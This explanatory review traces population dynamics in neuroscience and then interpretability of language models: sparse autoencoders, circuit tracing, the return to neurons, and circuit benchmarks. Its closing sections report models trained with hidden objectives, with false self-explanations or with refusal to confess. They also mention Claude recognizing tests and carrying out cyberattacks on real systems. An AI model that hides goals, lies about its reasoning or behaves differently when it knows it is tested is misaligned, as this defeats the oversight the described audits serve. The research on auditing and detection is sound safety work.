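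This is a good example of a concept that researchers could hardly have found by studying neurons one at a time. But a network that behaves like a monkey may use a different mechanism, and Mante has since helped to show that the recordings allow another explanation. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found that two kinds of model fitted the monkeys' data equally well. In one, the context changes the dynamics within the prefrontal cortex. In the other, it slightly changes the inputs. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024) concludes that its own data and the 2013 data rule out complete early filtering but are compatible with changes in the input. It adds that several other studies support early filtering, so the question is still open.

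### Testing manifolds by intervention

Since two mechanisms can produce the same trajectories, a manifold might describe a population's activity without explaining anything about it. One way to find out is to require an animal to produce activity outside the manifold. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, did this with a brain-computer interface, which turns neural activity directly into cursor movement. They chose how each neuron's activity would move the cursor, so they knew exactly which patterns would succeed.

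Two monkeys steered a cursor toward one of eight targets using 85 to 91 recorded signals from the motor cortex. Each day the researchers estimated a ten-dimensional manifold from the monkey's usual activity. The interface summarized the signals as ten patterns, then converted those patterns into a cursor velocity. Once the monkey controlled the cursor well, the researchers changed one of these steps.

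If they changed the second step, the monkey could still use its familiar patterns, but each pattern now moved the cursor differently. If they changed the first step, the monkey needed combinations of activity outside the manifold, which its neurons didn't normally produce. The monkeys regained much of their skill within a few hours when the new mapping lay inside the manifold (42 sessions), but usually improved little when it lay outside (54 sessions). After the inside sessions, they were also briefly worse at the original mapping, a common sign of learning.

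Sadtler and colleagues made sure that the two kinds of change were equally disruptive at first and required similar changes in the tuning of single neurons. The manifold is therefore a good explanation for the difference, but the experiment doesn't show what creates the manifold. The wiring may prevent other patterns, or the monkeys may have learned by re-aiming, as people do when an experimenter rotates their cursor. A monkey that only aims somewhere new will keep producing familiar patterns.

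The limit isn't permanent. In 2019, Emily Oby, Aaron Batista and colleagues trained monkeys on outside mappings for several days, and the monkeys learned to produce new patterns. The order of the patterns may be harder to change. In 2025, the same laboratory asked monkeys to produce their usual trajectories in reverse, and they couldn't. This fits the dynamical view, which predicts that a network's connections push its activity along certain paths. If the trajectories merely reflected what the monkeys had chosen to do, the monkeys should have been able to change them for a reward.

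Researchers can also perturb the state. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which mice had to remember a planned movement for a short time. Neural activity in the frontal cortex of both hemispheres predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to where it would have been. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. So each side can maintain the plan by itself and restore the other, which researchers could not have learned from the undisturbed trajectories.

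In 2024, Amit Vinograd, David Anderson and colleagues tested a line attractor in a similar way, in the hypothalamus of mice that were watching other mice fight. They used light to activate neurons selected from earlier recordings. As the theory of line attractors predicts, the effect of a push along the line lasted and further pushes added to it, while the effect of a push away from the line soon faded. Hu and colleagues warn that a structure revealed by an analysis is not automatically a mechanism. These experiments partly address that worry by showing how the system responds to a disturbance, but they don't identify the connections responsible.

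### Simple tasks and the number of dimensions

NIH's plan for the BRAIN Initiative had warned that early recordings might have few dimensions only because the animals' tasks were simple. In 2015, Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli showed how to estimate the limit a task sets on the number of dimensions. Neural activity changes smoothly, so a short, simple task can produce only a limited number of distinct patterns.

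If a reach lasts 600 milliseconds and neural activity takes about 100 milliseconds to change substantially, there is time for about six distinct patterns. If reaches less than 90 degrees apart produce similar activity, the full circle of directions allows about four distinct patterns. Multiplying the two gives a rough ceiling of 24 dimensions, even if the laboratory records a million neurons. When Gao and Ganguli made this kind of calculation for monkeys reaching in eight directions, the measured number of dimensions was close to the ceiling.

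Small laboratories can recover the main trajectories from a fairly small random sample of neurons, as long as the signals are spread widely across the population. But to find out whether the brain itself tends toward low-dimensional activity, they need the richer behavior and stimuli that NIH had called for.

Carsen Stringer and colleagues used much richer stimuli in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), recording about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at about 2,800 natural images. They showed each image twice to separate the repeatable response to the image from noise. The variance of the responses fell off slowly across dimensions, following a power law in which the nth dimension had about 1/n as much variance as the first. This pattern persisted when they altered the images to remove a similar power law from them.

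Stringer and colleagues also proved mathematically that if the variance fell off much more slowly, the responses would not be smooth, and a tiny change in an image could greatly change the activity. They concluded that the mouse's visual cortex uses about as many dimensions as it can while keeping its responses smooth. The activity would seem much lower-dimensional if measured by the participation ratio, which is only about 58 for variances that follow 1/n exactly over 10,000 dimensions.

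Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed that the method behind the 1/n result was biased, because noise can tilt the directions along which it measures the signal. They developed another method, checked it on simulated data with known answers, and used it to reanalyze the original recordings. The variance fell slowly at first and then about 20 percent more steeply than Stringer and colleagues had reported. Ten dimensions accounted for about 30 percent of the variation.

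The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the activity as "substantially lower-dimensional" than previously estimated. This useful correction came from better analysis of the same data. But if ten dimensions hold only 30 percent of the variation, the visual cortex still looks much more complex than the motor cortex did in the reaching studies. Pospisil and Pillow also found that existing models predicted the strongest dimensions at least 25 percent better than they predicted single neurons, which supports the idea that populations are easier to understand than individual neurons.

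The newest recordings, of up to a million neurons in mice, make the question harder. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* that the number of dimensions keeps growing with the number of neurons, and that most of these dimensions have no known link to what the mouse senses or does. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* puts the unexplained share at more than 90 percent. There were thousands of unexplained dimensions, spread across the cortex, and they changed over periods from less than a second to minutes. Vaziri, whose laboratory made the recordings, said "We don't know" about the dimensions' purpose, but suggested that they might reflect internal states such as hunger.

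These results seem to contradict the early studies, but Perich (2026) argues that the two mostly use the word "dimensionality" in different ways. His essay, *Dimensionality*, is about whether the subject is a distraction. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional, but describing its shape takes three dimensions once it is folded into a crane. Both numbers are correct, and which one a study reports depends on its method. Linear methods such as principal component analysis count the three dimensions that the folded shape occupies, while other methods try to recover the sheet's original two.

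Perich's best example comes from grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations. According to principal component analysis, the activity of more than a hundred grid cells in a rat occupied about six dimensions. Within those six, it lay on a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. A researcher who reported only the number of dimensions would have missed this shape, the most informative fact about the activity.

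Perich expects the true numbers to be higher than those in the early studies, which used constrained tasks, and thinks no single number can describe what a population computes. That seems right. The torus was informative because researchers had a theory that connected its shape to navigation, and nobody has a comparable theory for the thousands of extra dimensions in the mouse cortex.

### What came from data and what came from theory

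Physicists were using state spaces in the 19th century, long before any of these recordings. Hopfield described memories as attractors in 1982, and in 1996 Sebastian Seung used a line attractor to explain how the brain holds the eyes still. Mante and colleagues acknowledge that earlier theory had described line attractors and their relation to the selection vector. Theorists had also predicted the torus from models in which grid cells form an attractor network. In that case the idea came before the data, because researchers needed to record many grid cells at once to see the shape.

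The two most famous studies also relied largely on older recording methods. Seven of the nine datasets in the 2012 reaching study came from conventional single electrodes, and Mante and colleagues recorded most of their neurons in separate sessions. Both teams averaged each neuron's activity over many repetitions and combined the averages as if they had recorded all the neurons together. Patient researchers could have collected similar data many years earlier. These studies became possible mainly because researchers asked a question about the whole population and had the mathematics and computers to answer it.

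But theory alone would not have been enough. Some theorists had suggested that rhythmic activity might drive reaching, and Churchland and colleagues had theoretical reasons to look for dynamics, but they still call the rotations "something quite unexpected for a non-periodic behaviour". The finding that irrelevant motion reaches the prefrontal cortex counted against a widely accepted theory. In both cases the general concept came first, and the recordings showed which version of it to take seriously.

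So population dynamics is only partly an example of bigger data producing a new concept. It better illustrates how a few hundred neurons can be enough when researchers have a suitable theory to test. Mante and colleagues found the selection mechanism in a more unusual way, by taking apart an artificial network they had trained, in which they could examine every connection. They did not derive it from first principles or see it directly in the brain.

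## Sparse autoencoders: what scaling an interpretability tool has produced

Mante and colleagues analyzed an artificial network that had learned only one simple task. A large language model can have more than a million neurons and do thousands of tasks, so researchers must first decide what units to analyze. From 2023, the most popular way to find those units was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct another network's activity from a few features in a large dictionary. Within eight months, the largest dictionaries grew from about 131,000 features to 34 million. By late 2026, some researchers had gone back to studying neurons.

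### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of its layers contain a block of neurons called an MLP. Each neuron adds its output to the token's residual stream, a list of numbers that later layers take as input.

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. The problem looked worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, Korean text and other unrelated material. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

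The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons. Each property has its own direction in the space of neural activity, which corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If two properties seldom occur together, a slight overlap between their directions does little harm. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed superposition in toy networks. One network had 30 neurons for 400 invented properties, and it stored more of them when they occurred less often. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains this network for general readers.

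But neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A network with enough neurons for all its properties could still store them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Interpreting it would then require a different set of axes, but not a larger dictionary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of neuron activities at one token. The autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature is present:

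fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a threshold. This is the encoding step. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, each of which has length 1:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

The constant c is the same for every token. Training adjusts all these values to make the loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

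The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps most features at zero. Nobody specifies the features in advance. After training, a person or another language model names each feature based on the text that activates it most.

Suppose an invented model has two neurons and three properties. French text moves its activity along (1, 0), computer code along (0, 1) and DNA sequences along (0.6, 0.8). A DNA sequence with a strength of 5 produces the activity (3, 4), so the "French" neuron and the "code" neuron both fire. A trained autoencoder could encode this as follows, with c set to zero:

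| Feature | Encoding | Result for (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| French | max(0, x₁ − ¾x₂) | 0 |
| Code | max(0, x₂ − 4⁄3x₁) | 0 |
| DNA | max(0, 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 12.5) | 5 |

Decoding gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4) again, so there is no reconstruction error. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.5. Combining a French feature at strength 3 with a code feature at strength 4 would also rebuild the activity perfectly, but the loss would be 0.7, so training favors the DNA feature.

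This answer would be wrong for a French comment in code, which could produce exactly the same activity. The penalty rests on the assumption that the description with the fewest and weakest features is the true one. The decoder is also built on the assumption that features simply add up. Researchers at Anthropic wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024 that if features don't add up this way, "it's back to the drawing board".

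### From a one-layer model to Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic's 2023 study used a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. A human rater scored how well a single explanation fitted each neuron or feature. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 and the median feature scored 12. Researchers could isolate properties, such as DNA sequences and Arabic script, that they couldn't find in any single neuron. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science", betting that the field had the right concept and mainly needed scale.

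In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Some features were quite abstract, such as those for code errors and deception. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they set this feature to ten times its usual maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge.

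The dictionaries were far from complete. About 65 percent of the 34 million features were never active in a large sample of text. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. In June 2024, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When its researchers replaced part of the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq (2024) estimated a similar or greater loss for the best autoencoders of the time in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, and warned that researchers studying circuits would have to insert several autoencoders at once.

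### Circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present, but not how a model computes one from another. Transcoders are a variant designed to show this computation. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few features, instead of rebuilding a layer's activity.

In March 2025, Anthropic used transcoders with 30 million features to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced the MLPs with transcoders, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, which they pruned to the most important contributions. In the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". To test this explanation of the steps between the question and its answer,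 the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

The researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In their tests on a smaller model, the best replacement gave the same next token as the original about half the time. The graphs also treat which earlier tokens the model draws information from (its attention) as given, so they leave out the computation that determines this.

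### Unstable features and simple probes

If features are a model's basic parts, researchers should find the same ones whatever method they use. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested this in 2025. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others were more specific versions of features it already had. They also trained a second autoencoder, with a dictionary of about 2,300 features, on the directions of about 49,000 features from the language model GPT-2. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features related to science, Germany and fame. Larger dictionaries therefore capture features that smaller ones miss, but some of the features they contain can be divided further.

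The features an autoencoder learns also depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,072 features on the same data from the model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and 30 percent of the features matched. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which individual features were unstable but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible, which suggests that the autoencoders capture something real but divide it up differently each time.

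The sparsity penalty also causes a problem called absorption. A feature for words that begin with S may not activate on a particular S word if that word's own feature already encodes its first letter. A researcher who relied on the general feature would miss these exceptions without knowing it.

Researchers also trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated scores for how well the features could be explained were similar for random and trained models. One possible reason is that text itself contains many rare properties, which a random network preserves. This similarity makes a high average score poor evidence that researchers have found what a model learned, although some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation.

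The most influential test used a practical task, detecting harmful requests. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up a model's activity using weights fitted to labeled examples. Some of the requests were of kinds absent from the training examples. The probe was almost perfect even on these. Classifiers that combined 10 to 20 features did well on familiar kinds but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year from 113 classification tasks.

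### Replies and repairs

Defenders answered that these tests favor the probe because researchers already knew what to look for. A probe needs labeled examples, but an autoencoder can find a property nobody thought to label. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that the proper use of autoencoders is discovering unknown concepts. Anthropic tested this kind of use by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and autoencoders helped, although the successful teams could also search the training data for clues.

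This is a good reply to the probe results but not to the instability, because a researcher using a dictionary to explore a model wants to know whether the dictionary's features come from the model or from that particular dictionary.

Researchers also improved the autoencoders. OpenAI replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, which avoids shrinking their values. Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption by training nested dictionaries, in which a small set of general features has to reconstruct the model's activity on its own before more specific ones are added. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's activity in words.

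A harder problem is deciding what a feature should match. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the field still lacked a principled definition of a "concept". They propose treating a concept as a set of data points, such as all the texts about dogs. They then distinguish a feature that only detects the set from one that separates it from everything else or closely approximates it. Researchers could use these distinctions to state what they mean when they write that a model has learned a concept.

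### The return to neurons

Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce revived the case for neurons by revisiting an earlier comparison, in which circuits made of neurons had seemed much larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. That comparison had used the MLP's outputs, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the activity of the neurons themselves and found circuits about as small as those made of features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects.

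*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay Cammarata wrote in October 2026, criticized superposition more directly. Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, had helped discover the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata later found that nothing further along in the network uses that combination of neurons, so the network wasn't storing a car there.

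Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99 to 100 percent of neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Those with fewer neurons used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things in one neuron. In an earlier experiment, described in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, Anthropic also raised the share of neurons that people could quickly explain from 35 to 60 percent by changing how neurons respond to their input, though possibly by hiding other properties.

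For language models, Cammarata analyzed each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, calling each side a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures of jobs arise because a neuron's job expands step by step during training. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" later also detected "diy" and then "do it yourself".

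Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity one includes. The retrained image model is stronger evidence because it shows that a change of architecture could remove nearly all the confusion without adding neurons. But an image classifier may have fewer properties to represent than a language model.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the argument more rigorously. Curt Tigges had also worked on the Leask study. The new study used a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialized blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activity raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also described each neuron's job, and another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated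 a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, but the agents also wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, examines what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for Saint John, the Gospel writer. The neuron's activity in these two contexts looks arbitrary if one ignores the word it adds.

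Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's contribution with the J-lens, which estimates the concepts present at a model's intermediate layers. They tested the readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. The 1 percent figure isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's figures, because it covers a neuron's effect on single occasions. It also relies on the J-lens, whose readings can be noisy, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*.

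These findings weaken superposition as an account of MLP neurons, but not necessarily of the whole model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where information needs more compression, but not everywhere, because interference would add too much noise. If so, researchers who train autoencoders on the residual stream are addressing a real problem, while those who train them on neurons may be separating features that were already mostly separate.

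A model with readable neurons can still be complex. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of weak activity on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs to stay within the 2.9 percent limit falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grow, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. A researcher who could read all of these neurons would still have to work out how they interact.

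### What scale produced and what needed a new idea

Without larger dictionaries, researchers could not have found features for rare topics in commercial models or traced a model's steps from Dallas to Austin. But enlarging the dictionaries did not produce a fixed list of features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of a Gemma model and counted the features that reappeared when they repeated the training from new random starting values. When they enlarged the dictionary from about 32,000 to 1 million features, the number that reappeared rose only from 9,800 to 22,000, so their share of the dictionary fell from about 30 percent to 2 percent.

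Many of the stable features turned out to be neurons, which could already be identified in the model without a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 open transcoders for features whose encoding weights and output direction both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, such features made up 37 percent of the dictionary and 83 percent of all feature activity.

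Transcoders still have an advantage in detecting very specific properties. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76 percent of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Neurons were as easy to interpret as features when they were strongly active, but less so across their full range of activity. On the 113 classification tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoder features.

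Researchers returned to studying neurons mostly because their ideas changed. They separated positive from negative activity, ignored weak activity and examined neurons' outputs as well as what they respond to. They already had the data they needed, so the earlier pessimism was partly a failure of analysis. Scale also helped, because AI agents can now investigate far more neurons than people could, and newer models may have cleaner neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether the methods work on commercial models with unpublished architectures.

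### Full explanation or useful interventions

Researchers also disagree about what this work is for. Some want to explain completely how a network computes its outputs. In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, argues that understanding the mechanism helps most when outside tests can't distinguish between explanations. Gao points to progress with networks trained to have very few connections, which have simpler circuits. This approach changes the model rather than improving the tool for reading it, so researchers must still show that what they learn applies to ordinary models.

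The pragmatic camp judges methods by whether they help with a specific safety problem. Google DeepMind's team adopted this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), after giving up on reverse-engineering whole models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which sometimes recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic wanted to know how it would behave if it didn't recognize the test, and adding a direction to its activations worked better than more complex methods.

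Neurons have had mixed success by the pragmatic standard. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steer a model about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped to show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge only hide it. A partial explanation was useful in this case because testing only the model's answers could have suggested that the knowledge was gone.

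Anthropic's team, long the main advocate of full explanation, has also moved toward the pragmatic camp. On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers increasingly need to inspect their internal activity. The team also wants to find the causes of recent misbehavior by Claude, including cyberattacks on real systems, and can't wait for a full explanation of the model before doing so.

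## How far the neuroscience arguments apply to artificial neural networks

Researchers can measure an artificial network far more completely than anyone has measured a brain. They can read every weight (the strength of each connection) and the activity of every unit. They can also change a single value, leave everything else alone, and then undo the change, whereas a neuroscientist who destroys part of a mouse's brain cannot restore it. Networks are easy to copy, so many laboratories can study the same one. A network's developer also knows what data it learned from and what its training rewarded, while the brain has no written specification.

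Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that artificial neural networks are hard to understand mainly because they are complex, since nothing about them is hidden. Researchers with full access to a model therefore largely avoid two possible problems in neuroscience, too few measurements and the wrong kind of measurement. Their analysis may still be weak, and they may still lack the right concepts or a reliable way to check an explanation.

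### What an intervention can show

Even an exact intervention can mislead researchers. Hu and colleagues, who compare how neuroscientists and interpretability researchers infer mechanisms, give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the song worsens for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the region looks more necessary for singing than it is.

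In language models, researchers often remove attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. Later components then partly compensate, to a degree that depends on the text. This self-repair can make a head look less important than it is. In both neuroscience and interpretability, a researcher who removes a part measures the effect of losing it together with the reaction of everything connected to it. The interpretability researcher can at least record every later component and see which ones reacted.

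Hu and colleagues propose five principles for avoiding such mistakes:

1. Treat the choice of what to study (neurons, features, circuits or whole populations) as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present in a system from information the system uses.
3. Distinguish the finding that a part matters from an account of what it does.
4. Work out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across models, tasks and training runs, then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

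They add that every step depends on how researchers measure. For example, a component can seem more or less important depending on what activity researchers substitute for its own. Following most of these principles requires a different experiment rather than a larger one.

An earlier framework, *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024), builds on Marr's levels. It adds a level between the algorithm and the hardware for the basic operations that make up algorithms. It also calls for severe tests, which assess how likely a method would be to show that a proposed mechanism was absent if it were. One way to check this is to try the method on a system whose design is known, as Jonas and Kording did with their chip. Neither framework comes with evidence that researchers who follow it produce better explanations,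 but several of the problems the frameworks describe have since appeared in experiments.

### Networks with known answers

In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Users therefore know exactly which algorithm the network runs. But most of the weights are zero, and the network never stores properties in overlapping directions, so an interpretability method could succeed on it and fail on a trained model.

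*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents 86 small transformers trained to follow known procedures, intended as more realistic test cases. One network computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the input c, x, a, the correct answers are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One component is supposed to mark each x, and another to average the marks. To enforce this, the training procedure can run the network on c, x, a while replacing the first component's activity with its activity on x, x, a. If that component does the marking, the answers should become 1, 1 and 2/3, and training penalizes the network if they don't. Training also penalizes the network if its answers change when the activity of components that should play no part is swapped.

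Gupta and colleagues tested five automated methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. The ACDC method, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 4 times in 10,000. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, did not show which was better. Knowing the correct circuits therefore made it possible to rank these two methods, at least for tiny networks that each do one task. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because the networks have too few features.

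*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a newer test network that processes ordinary language. The same number of neurons fire on each pass, so researchers know which ones a method should recover. Transcoders matched the true neurons 52.6 percent more closely than sparse autoencoders did. But a list of active neurons gives less information than a program, so this is a weaker check than InterpBench.

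A search method also needs a way to recognize a good circuit. The usual score is faithfulness. To compute it, researchers keep the proposed circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the network (often with signals from a different prompt), and measure how closely the output matches the original. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether the one with the better score also gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts. Among circuits that four automated methods had found in language models, the circuit with the better score gave the full model's answer less often in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs. On InterpBench networks, an altered circuit sometimes scored higher than the true one.

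The cause resembles the songbird problem, because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the signals the circuit receives. Geng and colleagues reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors they had selected by restoring some of the original signals. Their test of answers also replaces signals, so passing it doesn't prove that a circuit is the true mechanism. But the finding is a serious problem for automated searches, since a faster search guided by a faulty score will mostly find circuits that merely score well.

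### Information that is present but not used

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict what a model will do. The researchers trained 720 versions of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each version followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. An AI system saw ten decisions, plus the output of one tool, and had to guess the rule. Another AI system then applied the guessed rule to 90 new cases.

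The researchers also varied what the models would reveal about themselves. Some had learned to explain their rule honestly, some to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining. The table shows the percentage of new cases predicted correctly:

| Extra information | No explanation training | Honest | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
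| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. It helped even when a model's explanations were false, while autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason when they examined what the tools' scores depended on. With relevance patching, whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56 percent of the variation in scores. With the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, it accounted for only about 2 percent, while the identity of the fact accounted for 47 percent. The logit lens was detecting information that the model had but didn't necessarily use. The International Brain Laboratory faces the same difficulty with the choice signals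 it found across the brain, but Zhong and colleagues could check the answer because they had written the rules.

The test may have put autoencoders at a disadvantage because other researchers had trained them on the original Gemma model, not the altered versions. The rules also concerned facts stated explicitly in the input, which favors a method that scores the input.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants an objective in a model and other teams try to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit at Anthropic in which four teams investigated a model. Its planted objective was to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. The three successful teams used autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model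 reveal the objective. The fourth team failed, but it had access to neither the weights nor the training data, so the audit doesn't show how much of the other teams' success came from looking inside the model.

Human teams are hard to assemble and can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and trained the versions not to confess. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

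The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. In that tool, a second AI system wrote openings for many different texts, and the model continued them. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation. With it, one model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers wrote the parts of users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the hidden behavior.

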